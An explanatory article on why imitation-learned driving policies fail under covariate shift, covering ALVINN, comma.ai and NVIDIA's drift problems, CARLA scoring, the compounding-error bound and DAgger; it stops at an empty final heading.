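# Why imitation-learned driving policies fail when their inputs shift, and the case for redundancy

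## How a car learns to drive by imitation, and how its inputs can shift

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns a car's sensor data into a planned path, or directly into steering and speed. Engineers train it as one system, usually by having it copy recorded driving. The idea dates from 1988, and companies such as Tesla and Wayve now build on versions of it. Such a policy can drive well on familiar inputs and fail abruptly on unfamiliar ones. Its inputs can become unfamiliar because its own small errors put the car in situations the recorded driver never faced, or because weather, sun or a faulty sensor changes the data while the road stays the same. Engineers disagree about how many of these failures better training can prevent, and about when a car also needs extra sensors or a backup system.

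### What goes in and what comes out

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small imitation-learned policy, with about 1.36 million parameters, built in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Twenty times a second, the network receives a forward camera image of 96 by 96 pixels, a coarse overhead grid of laser measurements, a few speed and acceleration readings, and 25 points that mark the middle of the lane ahead at two-metre intervals. It uses the last five frames, a quarter of a second of driving, to compute throttle, brake and steering values.

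Other policies output a path. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that combines camera and laser data to predict a route and a target speed. A separate controller must then turn the route into steering movements, which is extra work. But *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a network that outputs raw controls specialises in the handling of one vehicle and transfers poorly to others.

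A modular system splits driving among separate programs. Perception software finds cars, people and lane lines, prediction software estimates where the other road users will go, and planning software chooses a path. Stanley, the car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty such modules. When a modular car misbehaves, engineers can often trace the fault to one module. But people must decide in advance what information each module passes on. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a ball that rolls into the road. The car should slow down on a residential street, where a child may follow the ball, but on a motorway, braking hard may be more dangerous than hitting it. To handle both cases, engineers have to include balls among the objects that perception detects and write planning rules for each kind of road.

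An end-to-end policy has no such list. It can in principle use any pattern in the data, such as the glow of a hidden car's headlights on a wall, but engineers find its mistakes much harder to explain. In practice the two designs overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that many current end-to-end systems still produce maps or object lists as intermediate steps. They count as end-to-end because their designers train the parts together for the final driving task.

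### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a driving policy by imitation. An expert drives while a computer records the sensor data and the expert's actions. The expert may be a person, but in simulation it is often a program that can read the simulator's internal state, including the exact position of every other car. The network then learns from the recording alone.

Write $o_i$ for the sensor data in recorded frame $i$, $a_i$ for the expert's action in that frame, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with its adjustable weights $\theta$. Training searches for the weights that make the average loss over all $N$ frames as small as possible:

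$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(o_i),\, a_i\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard choice, the squared difference between the two steering angles, so an error of 2° produces four times the loss of an error of 1°.

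Most of the trouble comes from the index $i$, which runs only over frames from the expert's drives. A car 30 cm to the right of the lane centre on a straight road should turn slightly left. But if the expert always stayed within 10 cm of the centre, no recorded frame shows the road from the car's position, so no term in the sum penalises turning right there. Tampuu and colleagues observe that a driver who stays near the middle never demonstrates recovery. Kieto's recordings begin at random positions up to 25 cm to either side, mainly for variety, but a car at 30 cm would be outside even that range of starting positions.

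The network will still produce a steering angle, because it computes an output for any image. The angle may well be right, since networks often generalize well to inputs slightly beyond their training data, but the training procedure did not test whether this one does.

### Two sources of covariate shift

Statisticians call the problem covariate shift. The distribution of inputs changes between training and use, while the correct response to each input stays the same. The car now receives views from 30 cm off centre that were absent from the recording. The correct response to them is a gentle turn back towards the centre, just as it was when the recording was made.

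A shift is self-induced when the policy's own errors cause it. If the policy leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the lane's direction, then at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) the car drifts about 17 cm sideways every second. It is 30 cm off centre in under two seconds. By then the policy has made about 34 decisions at Kieto's rate, each of which helped produce the input for the next. As the car moves farther from the centre, the images resemble the recording less and the steering may get worse, so errors can compound.

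A policy can also shift its own inputs without drifting sideways. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a policy that receives its own previous action as an input. In recorded driving, a frame with the brake on nearly always follows another frame with the brake on, so the policy can reach a low loss by repeating the previous action. On the road, if it brakes once by mistake, its next input includes that braking, so it keeps braking.

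External shift comes from the world or the hardware. Suppose the same car, still 30 cm off centre, turns to face a low sun. The lane and the traffic are where they were, but the camera image now has a white patch over the lane line. Chen and colleagues list other such changes: rain, fog and snow, nightfall, an unfamiliar region, the step from a simulator to real roads, and a sensor with a different resolution or mounting position. Some of these changes are sensor perturbations, which, like glare, alter the sensor data but leave the road scene itself unchanged. Moving to a new city is not a sensor perturbation because the scene changes too.

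A camera knocked slightly out of alignment also changes the input data. In *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026) calculate that a one-degree error in the alignment of a camera and a laser sensor displaces an object 100 m away by 1.75 m. At 17 m the displacement is 30 cm, so the lane ahead of a perfectly centred car can appear 30 cm to one side. This case does not quite fit the definition, because moving the camera also changes which steering angle fits a given image, but Chen and colleagues still group it with the other changes of domain.

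The two sources of shift combine on the road. Glare can cause a steering error that moves the car off centre, and the network then has to steer from a view that is both off-centre and washed out by the sun. Few recordings will contain many frames like that.

These shifts need different remedies, though. When the car is 30 cm off centre, the road is still clearly visible, so examples of recovery could teach the policy what to do. More recordings of sunny evenings may help with glare that leaves the lane line faint but present in the pixels. If the glare saturates the pixels, the image no longer contains the line's position, and training can't recover it from that image. The car then needs information from another source, such as earlier frames or another sensor, or it needs to slow down.

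### What an average error leaves out

Engineers usually test a cloned policy on recorded frames kept out of training. A low error suggests that the policy will do well on similar frames, but it is little evidence of how the policy will do on others. Suppose a test set has 10,000 frames, and the policy's steering is off by 0.5° in 9,990 of them and by 10° in the ten that show the car 30 cm from the centre. The average error is 0.51°, barely above the 0.50° it would be without those ten frames.

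Real data are similarly lopsided. Kieto's recordings include left turns, right turns and straight runs by design, yet 89% of the resulting five-frame samples show straight driving and only 2% show any braking, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the approach and the exit. Kieto's held-out frames also came from the same recordings as the training frames. The error on those held-out frames therefore measures how well the policy fills in missing moments of drives already partly in the training set, and Kieto does not use it as evidence of driving ability.

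Averaging the errors also discards their order and direction, as Codevilla and colleagues explain. A policy that alternates between errors of 1° to the left and 1° to the right has the same mean squared error as one that always errs by 1° to the right. The first policy makes the car wobble along its lane, but the second eventually takes it off the road.

### Open-loop tests, closed-loop tests and the driving score

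Checks of this kind are open-loop tests, which compare a policy's outputs with recorded expert driving without letting those outputs move the car. A policy that pulls to the right never gets 30 cm off centre in such a test, because every new frame was recorded from the expert's position. Low sun is a partial exception. If the recording contains glare, the test shows the policy's immediate response to it, but not where that response would have taken the car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover as things that open-loop tests cannot measure.

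Open-loop tests also penalize acceptable driving that differs from the recording. A driver who has to merge into a turning lane can often do so now or a few seconds later, but the recording contains only one of these choices, so a policy that picks the other scores worse. Researchers keep using open-loop tests because they are cheap and repeatable and can use real sensor data.

In a closed-loop test, the policy's outputs move the car and so determine the policy's next inputs. If the car drifts, the policy has to correct it. These tests take place on real roads or, far more cheaply, in simulators, where a crash does no damage. However, a simulator's images and traffic only approximate the real ones, so a policy that succeeds in simulation may still fail on real roads.

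CARLA's main closed-loop measure, the driving score, is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, hitting a fixed object multiplies the factor by 0.65 and running a red light multiplies it by 0.70. If the car drifts from its 30 cm offset into a barrier, then runs a red light that the sun has washed out, and stops for good after 80% of the route, its driving score is 80 × 0.65 × 0.70 = 36.4 out of 100.

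This formula rewarded stopping early. If the same car had finished the route but hit another vehicle, which multiplies the score by a further 0.60, its score would have fallen to 27.3. CARLA reports that teams noticed this and began to look for the best moment to stop. Since March 2025 the scoring has followed CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, which sets the penalty factor at 1 / (1 + the sum of the penalties). A fixed object now adds 0.60 to that sum, a red light 0.40 and another vehicle 0.70. The car that stops gets 80 × 1/2 = 40, and the car that continues gets 37. Stopping still scores higher in this example, but by much less.

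Because of the change, CARLA advises against comparing scores from the two versions. Nguyen and colleagues use the 2.0 formula, and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* multiplies penalties in the same way. All three versions base the collision penalty on what the car hits, not how hard it hits, so a scrape along a barrier carries the same penalty as a head-on crash into it.

### What cameras, lidar and radar measure

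A camera measures the light that reaches each of its pixels, which gives it enough colour and fine detail to read a sign or follow a painted line. A single camera does not measure distance or speed, so software has to infer both from cues such as the apparent size of objects. Darkness, fog, raindrops, dirt on the lens and direct sun degrade the image. Iqbal and colleagues note that LED traffic lights also flicker rapidly, so a short exposure can catch a lit lamp in its off phase and record it as dark.

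Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. Light that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 m, so the object is 30 m away. Many pulses together give a precise three-dimensional map of the surfaces around the car, day or night. Rain and fog scatter and weaken the beam. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* cites experiments in which heavy rain of 45 mm an hour cut lidar's recognition distance by about 30%. It also cites reports that lidar registered nothing beyond 20 m in fog with 50 m visibility.

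Radar sends out radio waves and uses their echoes to measure distance and, from the change in frequency that motion causes, relative speed. At the frequency that car radars use, the waves pass through rain and fog with little loss. However, *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that radar's coarse resolution limits how well it can classify objects or map the surroundings. Echoes that bounce off several surfaces can also cause errors.

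Sensors can degrade without failing. *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision Systems* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a camera whose range drops from 100 m to 20 m in heavy rain. A car that doesn't account for the drop may treat the road beyond 20 m as empty when it is only out of the camera's range.

In low sun, the car's camera may fail to detect the lane line while its lidar still measures the kerb, although Smith and colleagues note that direct sunlight can disturb lidar too. Radar still detects the vehicle ahead, but it cannot detect paint on the road. In fog, the camera and lidar both get worse.

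Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors in one model or one estimate of the scene. Redundancy means having a second way to perform a function, which still works when the first fails. A fallback takes over when the main system fails or exceeds its limits. It can be a driver, a second system or a controlled stop.

A car can have sensor fusion without redundancy. If a single network takes in both camera and lidar data but steers badly whenever glare turns the camera image white, the lidar gives no protection against glare, even though it may improve driving on ordinary days. Two separate systems do not guarantee redundancy either, because fog or a shared design flaw can disable both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

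## ALVINN: the first imitation-learned driver and its missing recovery data

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a van. The van, called Navlab, was a modified Chevrolet with a video camera, a laser rangefinder and several computers. Pomerleau soon saw that a careful driver's example was incomplete because it never showed the network how to get back to the middle of the road. He used software to create the missing off-center views, and engineers were still using versions of this method more than thirty years later.

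### Five hidden units and thirty steering directions

*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) describes the simplest form of the network. Software shrinks the camera image to 30 by 32 pixels. Each of five hidden, or intermediate, units then computes one number from all 960 pixel values. Those five numbers feed 30 output units, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network has about 5,000 connections, so even Kieto's small policy is more than 250 times as large.

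Pomerleau did not train the network to switch on one output unit and leave the rest off. The target was a hill of activation centred on the correct direction:

$$x_i = e^{-d_i^2/10}$$

Here $x_i$ is the desired activation of unit $i$, and $d_i$ is its distance, counted in units, from the correct direction. A unit at the correct direction should have activation 1, a unit two places away 0.67, and a unit five places away 0.08. To steer, the software finds the most active unit and takes the centre of mass of the hill of activation around it, so the chosen direction can fall between two units. The hill also makes learning easier, because the desired outputs change only slightly when the road moves slightly in the image.

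The first version, which Pomerleau presented in *ALVINN* at a 1988 conference, was larger, with 29 hidden units and a second input, a coarse image from the laser rangefinder. When Pomerleau replaced that image with a constant one that showed no obstacles, the van followed the road just as well. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) therefore drops the rangefinder from the road-following network. But it also reports separate networks that used laser images to avoid obstacles and to follow roads in total darkness, where a camera is of little use. The laser made no measurable difference to road following in daylight, but that result did not predict its value at night.

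### Training on 1,200 artificial roads

Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, because collecting real ones in every kind of light and weather would have taken too much work. Training took about 40 passes through the set. On new simulated images, the network's steering was within two output units of the correct answer about 90% of the time. On a real 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, it drove the van at half a metre per second, and later at 1.8 metres per second, in sun, rain and snow.

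Drawing the scenes took about six hours of computer time, and training took another 45 minutes. A more serious problem was that the artificial roads differed from the real ones. When the artificial roads curved less than the test road, the network steered badly on sharp curves. This was an external shift, from simulator to road. Multi-lane roads would have needed a far more elaborate drawing program.

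One advantage of the artificial scenes was that the program could place the imaginary camera anywhere. The training set could therefore include views from the side of the road, each paired with the steering that would bring the van back. Pomerleau lost these examples when he moved to real driving, and he had to find another way to supply them.

### What a good driver leaves out

In the new scheme, which Pomerleau called training "on-the-fly", a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour (6 km/h) while the network trained on the current camera image and steering direction. Pomerleau named two problems with doing this naively.

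One was the lack of recovery examples, which the 1988 paper had already warned about.

The other problem is repetition. A long straight stretch produces a long run of nearly identical images, all labelled "straight ahead". Each update pushes the network towards that output, until it steers straight everywhere and has lost what it learned about curves, even though the driver demonstrated how to take them.

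### Shifting the image and correcting the label

Pomerleau's solution was to make 14 more images from each camera image by shifting the scene seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 m. The most extreme views showed the road as if the van were 1.75 m out of position. The software moved pixels near the bottom of the image more than those higher up, because nearby ground appears to move more when a camera moves sideways. If the van was 30 cm off centre, its camera view would now fall between two of the training images.

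Each shifted image also needed a new steering label. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* explains the rule. The driver's steering was leading the van towards some point a fixed distance ahead, and the corrected label is the direction that leads to the same point from the shifted position. If the point lies a distance $L$ ahead of the van and $s$ to one side, the arc that reaches it has radius

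$$r = \frac{L^2 + s^2}{2s}$$

Suppose the driver is going straight along a straight road and $L$ is 7 m, the distance Pomerleau used in the first ALVINN. The label for an image that shows the van 0.25 m too far right is a left turn with a radius of about 98 m. At 1.75 m, the turn is much tighter, with a radius of about 15 m.

The original image and its 14 shifted copies then replaced 15 old examples in a buffer of 200 training examples. Ten of the discarded examples were those on which the network had the lowest error, typically views of straight road. This kept views of curves in the buffer during long straight stretches. The software chose the other five at random. Otherwise, any example recorded while the driver was steering wrongly would have stayed in the buffer indefinitely, because the network's error on it would have stayed high.

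After each replacement, the software updated the weights once using all 200 examples and then took a new camera image. About 50 of these cycles, or roughly five minutes, were enough to train the network. It learned from only about 50 real images, one for every 11 metres of road, which the shifts turned into 750 examples.

It could then drive at 20 miles per hour (32 km/h), the van's top speed. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a lined highway. They drove for up to half a mile, or 90 seconds at full speed, until the road ended or the van reached a difficult intersection. Pomerleau's thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), reports speeds of up to 55 miles per hour (89 km/h) and describes the added artificial images of rare situations as crucial to reliable driving.

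### Which errors the shifts cover

Sideways shifts prepare the network for a van that is in the wrong place but still points along the road. A drifting van usually points the wrong way too, so the 1990 version combined random shifts of up to 1.25 m with rotations of up to 6°.

Both kinds of change rearrange an image the camera has already taken, so they can't add scenery it never recorded. Pomerleau once trained a network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The network drove well in the direction it was trained on, but on the way back the van swerved from one side of the road to the other. The network had come to rely mostly on the ditch, which was on the right in all the training images, including the shifted ones, and was now on the left. At forks, the network had a different problem: it could output two steering directions at once, one for each branch, and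 the van's steering would oscillate between them.

The engineer also has to guess in advance how large the errors will be. With DAgger, a later training method, the engineer instead collects the situations the policy actually gets into and asks the expert what to do in them.

### Detecting an unfamiliar road

Since no training set would cover every road, Pomerleau also looked for a way to detect when the network was unreliable. *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) adds 960 output units to the network and trains them to reproduce the input image from the same five hidden-unit values that produce the steering. Five values cannot describe an arbitrary image, so training leads the hidden units to encode whatever varies most in the training images, such as the position of the road edges. If the van comes to a fork or a second lane, the hidden units cannot encode it well,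 so the reconstruction is poor.

The software compares the input image $I$ with the reconstruction $R$ by computing their correlation:

$$\rho(I,R) = \frac{\overline{IR} - \bar{I}\,\bar{R}}{\sigma_I\,\sigma_R}$$

The bars denote averages over all pixels, and $\sigma_I$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two images. The reconstruction error is $1 - \rho$. Pomerleau chose correlation because it is unaffected by differences in overall brightness and contrast, which can vary even when the road is familiar.

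Pomerleau tested the method on a quarter-mile stretch of road that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street, using a network trained for one lane. The reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error, with a correlation of 0.92. That is impressive for a signal the van can compute without being given the correct steering direction, but the result comes from a single short route.

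The Navlab drove more slowly when the reconstruction was poor. It also ran several networks at once and steered with whichever one reconstructed the scene best, which let it drive on one-, two- and four-lane roads at up to 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). If all of them reconstructed the scene badly, the van could detect that it had no suitable network, but it would still need a fallback to locate the road.

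The method depends on a small, narrowly trained network, as Pomerleau acknowledged. A network that can reconstruct almost any image gives little warning. The method may also miss steering errors in familiar scenes. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tests SelfOracle, a later driving monitor that also uses reconstruction error, and finds signs of trouble in images from up to six seconds before a misbehaviour.

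### The same drift at comma.ai and NVIDIA

George Hotz founded comma.ai, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, around 2016. The plan was to collect a lot of human driving and train a network to predict the steering angle from the camera image. In *Imitation Learning*, Hotz recalls that the first model had a very low error on recordings kept out of training but couldn't drive straight on a highway. After perhaps ten seconds, it would drift to one side of the lane.

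Hotz blames self-induced shift, made worse because successive steering errors are usually correlated. Suppose every error moves the car 1 cm. If all the errors go the same way, the car is a metre off after 100 steps. If they go left and right at random, it is typically about 10 cm off, but the expected distance keeps growing. To stay near the centre, the car needs a correction proportional to its offset. If each step removes a tenth of the offset, even a constant 1 cm push to the right leaves the car only about 10 cm off centre. comma.ai did this by training a second model to locate the lane lines and using its output to correct the steering. That worked, but engineers now had to define and label lane lines, which they had hoped to avoid.

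Real drivers wander a little, so recordings contain some off-centre views. But a driver who is 10 cm off centre on a motorway will often carry on straight, and a network trained on such recordings learns to do the same. Pomerleau's corrected labels therefore mattered as much as the shifted images.

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at NVIDIA, who credited ALVINN as an inspiration, used extra cameras to collect some of the missing recovery data (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). They mounted three cameras behind the windscreen of their recording car, and the left and right ones recorded what the centre camera would see if the car were off centre. Software generated the views for other shifts and all rotations, and each altered image got a steering label that would bring the car back within two seconds. After training on less than a hundred hours of driving, the system steered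 about 98% of the time on a typical local trip, not counting lane changes and turns onto other roads.

Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) recount in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that their first test robot drifted off a path after a few tens of metres. They suspected that the robot could recover from a sideways error but not from pointing the wrong way. Once they added rotated images to the training data, it stayed on the path.

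The altered images later caused a subtler failure. The software treated the ground as flat, so shifting an image bent lampposts and other upright objects. In 2019 the team's networks were improving in a simulator that used the same image shifts, but driving less steadily on real roads. The networks had learned to steer by the distortions. In training, the correct path was the one the human drove, and images from that path needed no distortion, so the amount of distortion revealed the correct path. The team then used the centre of the lane as the label instead. Human drivers wander around that centre with a standard deviation of about 20 cm, so the distortion no longer reliably indicated where to steer, and road performance recovered.

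External shift remained a separate problem. Before a public demonstration in Las Vegas, NVIDIA tuned its car on the demonstration course during a rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes after organisers changed the fences and banners around the track. The team fixed both problems by retraining with new recordings, but only after the problems had appeared.

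comma.ai now lets its policies practise recovery in simulation. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, describe two simulators built from real driving data. One shifts recorded images, and the other is a world model, a neural network that generates driving video in response to the policy's actions. Both could train a driving policy. The company trained the policy in *openpilot 0.11*, a 2026 release, entirely inside a world model. The older simulator, which shifted recorded images, could show only small departures from the recorded speed, and policies trained in it did not reliably reach a sensible speed on the highway.

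## The compounding-error theorem and the DAgger experiments

NVIDIA's first test robot and comma.ai's first model drifted off course because small steering errors led to views missing from their training data. Years earlier, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, had worked out how badly such errors can compound over a whole drive. Their result describes the worst case, and researchers still disagree about how closely real robots and cars approach it.

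### The T²ε bound

Suppose a policy makes $T$ decisions on a drive, and each step of the drive has a cost between 0 (no problem) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let $\varepsilon$ be the average rate at which the policy's action differs from the expert's in the situations that the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the expected total cost $J$ of the policy $\pi$ can exceed that of the expert $\pi^*$ by an amount that grows with the square of $T$:

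$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

An open-loop test can estimate $\varepsilon$. It gives no hint of the factor $T^2$, which comes from the policy's influence on its own inputs.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give an informal derivation. Suppose the policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step until its first mistake, and is lost from then on. For the first mistake to come at step $t$, the policy must make $t-1$ correct decisions and then a wrong one, which has probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$. The car then spends the remaining $T-t+1$ steps in error. Summing over every possible time of the first mistake gives the expected number of steps in error:

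$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make the first mistake, and the other from how much of the drive that mistake ruins.

Suppose a policy makes 10 decisions a second for one minute ($T = 600$) and gets one decision in 10,000 wrong ($\varepsilon = 0.0001$). If errors don't compound, it makes 0.06 mistakes a minute, or one every 17 minutes. If the car never recovers from its first mistake, it spends an average of about 18 of the 600 steps in error, compared with the theorem's upper bound of 36. About 94% of these one-minute drives contain no mistake, and in the other 6% the car spends about half the minute in error on average.

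The bound is twice the informal estimate because the mistakes need not be spread evenly over the drive. If the policy makes all its mistakes on the first decision, an average rate of 0.0001 over 600 steps means a 6% chance of getting that decision wrong, and 6% of 600 steps is 36. The bound is therefore tight, meaning that nobody can prove a smaller one without further assumptions.

The bound is still a worst case, not a prediction. A car that ends up 30 cm off centre and steers back may be in error for a second or two rather than a whole minute. The bound also stops being informative on long drives. An hour at 10 decisions a second has 36,000 steps, but $T^2\varepsilon$ is 129,600 steps in error, more than the drive contains.

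Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning makes no mistakes after a single demonstration on the example that Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. The example proves that the loss of a policy with a low error rate can grow quadratically, but not that cloning would produce such a policy. Rajaraman and colleagues also constructed harder problems, in which the loss of any learner grows with $T^2$ for a given number of demonstrations, even if the learner can query the expert while it practises. In these problems the learner can end up in states it has never seen, where it has no information about what the expert would do or where any action leads. If the expert always does the same thing in the same state and the learner is given an exact model of how the world responds to actions, the loss grows no faster than $T^{1.5}$.

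### DAgger: labels for the policy's own mistakes

Later in 2010, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed to train the policy on the situations it gets itself into. They called the method DAgger, for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset and any first policy.
2. In round $i$, set a probability $\beta_i$ that the expert, and not the current policy, chooses the action at each step. In the first round $\beta_1$ is usually 1, so the expert does all the driving.
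3. Drive with this mixture and record every situation that comes up.
4. Get the expert's action for each of these situations, including those that the expert would have avoided.
5. Add the new pairs of situation and action to the dataset, and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next policy on the whole dataset.
7. After $N$ rounds of steps 2 to 6, return the policy that performed best in validation.

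In the simplest version, the first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. From the second round on, $\beta_i$ is 0, so the policy does all the driving and the expert only supplies labels. If the cloned policy drifts 30 cm to the right, the second round adds frames from that position, each labelled with a gentle left turn.

Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds and enough data in each, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

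$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not grow with $T$. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best available policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof compares drives that differ in one decision. In one drive, the policy drives for $t$ steps and the expert finishes the trip. In the other, the expert takes over one step earlier. The drives differ only if the policy and the expert disagree at that step, and the disagreement adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Moving the handover from the end of the drive back to the start takes $T$ such comparisons, and their differences add up to at most $uT\varepsilon$.

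So $u$ measures how recoverable mistakes are. In the one-minute example, ignoring the constant, a mistake that adds one step of cost has $u = 1$, and the extra cost is again 0.06 steps. If the expert needs two seconds to bring the car back, with full cost at every step, $u$ is 20 and the extra cost is 1.2 steps. If the mistake puts the car in a ditch, $u$ is 600 and the extra cost is again 36 steps. Because $u$ is the maximum over all possible mistakes in any situation the policy reaches, a single unguarded drop beside the road can make it large.

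The guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The training loss must be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which is true of simple linear controllers but not of deep networks. $\varepsilon_N$ may also be larger than the original $\varepsilon$, because the same network now has to learn recovery as well as normal driving.

### The kart that stopped falling off

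Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the policy set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image. The policy was a linear controller, even simpler than ALVINN's network. It multiplied each colour value by a weight and added the results. A human expert supplied the correct joystick position for each image.

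The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off anywhere. When it did, the game put it back in the centre of the track. The researchers counted falls per lap. They ran 20 rounds of training, each with one lap, or about 1,000 images.

More expert laps did not improve the behaviour-cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and the later ones added no examples of recovery. The policy from SMILe, an earlier interactive method that picks at random among the policies from all its rounds, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15.

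The contrast with cloning is persuasive because a better choice of training images was enough to keep even such a limited controller on the track. But the test used one track with no traffic, and the game limited the damage from any fall by returning the kart to the centre.

In a second experiment, with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing right against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's policies got stuck too, but the program then labelled those positions, and later policies learned to get free. A program can easily label any number of mistakes, which is one reason DAgger suits simulators.

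### Who labels a real car's mistakes?

On a road, step 3 of the loop means letting an unreliable policy steer a real car into trouble. Step 4 is also awkward, because a person who labels during the drive has to turn a wheel that isn't steering the car, and so loses the feedback that drivers partly rely on to judge a turn. Labelling afterwards from video removes even more of that feedback. Foster, Block and Misra note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) that such access to an expert is costly or infeasible in many applications.

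Human-gated DAgger is a more practical version in which a person watches the policy drive and demonstrates the correction by taking over when it goes wrong. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a partly automated form of it on a simulated robot arm. In each round they ran the policy, recorded its failures, and marked by hand the moment in each failure when someone should have stepped in. They then reset the simulator to that moment and collected a correction. They did this for only five of the 15 settings they studied because the marking took so much work.

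Engineers can't return a car on a real road to the moment before a mistake. A test driver can take over, and the recording of what follows is useful training data. But a careful test driver takes over early, so the recordings will contain few of the large errors that the policy most needs to learn to recover from. Pomerleau avoided this problem by shifting images and computing their labels, and closed-loop reinforcement learning needs no labels because it scores the results of the policy's actions.

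### When cloning needs no extra data for longer drives

For over a decade, the $T^2$ bound was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues revisited this argument by analysing behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. The policy assigns a probability to every possible action, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action. Engineers already use this loss widely, including to train language models.

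For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, Foster and colleagues proved that the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $n$ is the number of demonstration drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $R$ is the largest total reward a drive can earn. The length $T$ does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$, so the shortfall grows in proportion to $T$, as in DAgger's guarantee for recoverable mistakes.

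The proof counts whole drives instead of single decisions. The policy and the expert produce the same drive until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so covariate shift doesn't affect it. Logarithmic loss reduces this chance at a rate that depends on the number of drives, not their length.

A disagreement can still ruin the rest of a drive. In the one-minute example, the policy disagrees with the expert at least once in 5.8% of drives. If every step of those drives counts as lost, the expected loss is about 35 steps per drive, almost as high as the old bound. The amount of data needed does change, because reducing the 5.8% to 1% takes no more demonstrations for long drives than for short ones.

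The experimental results mostly matched the theory. A simulated two-legged walker did about equally well, relative to its expert, on tasks of 50 to 500 steps. In a toy driving game, where a car moves forward one cell at a time and changes lanes to avoid obstacles, performance got slightly worse as the course got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer courses requiring a more complex expert.

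The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, which the researchers ensured in their experiments by giving both the same kind of network. It also requires that the policy use the same weights throughout the drive, as driving networks do. If the expert acts partly at random, the data needed again grows with $T^2$ in the worst case.

Foster and colleagues showed that, under these conditions, no interactive method can improve on cloning for every set of policies. They still expect interaction to help in practice, and give an example in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but any error in it is easy to correct on the second. Cloning has to learn the hard move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the correction.

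### Exponential growth with continuous actions

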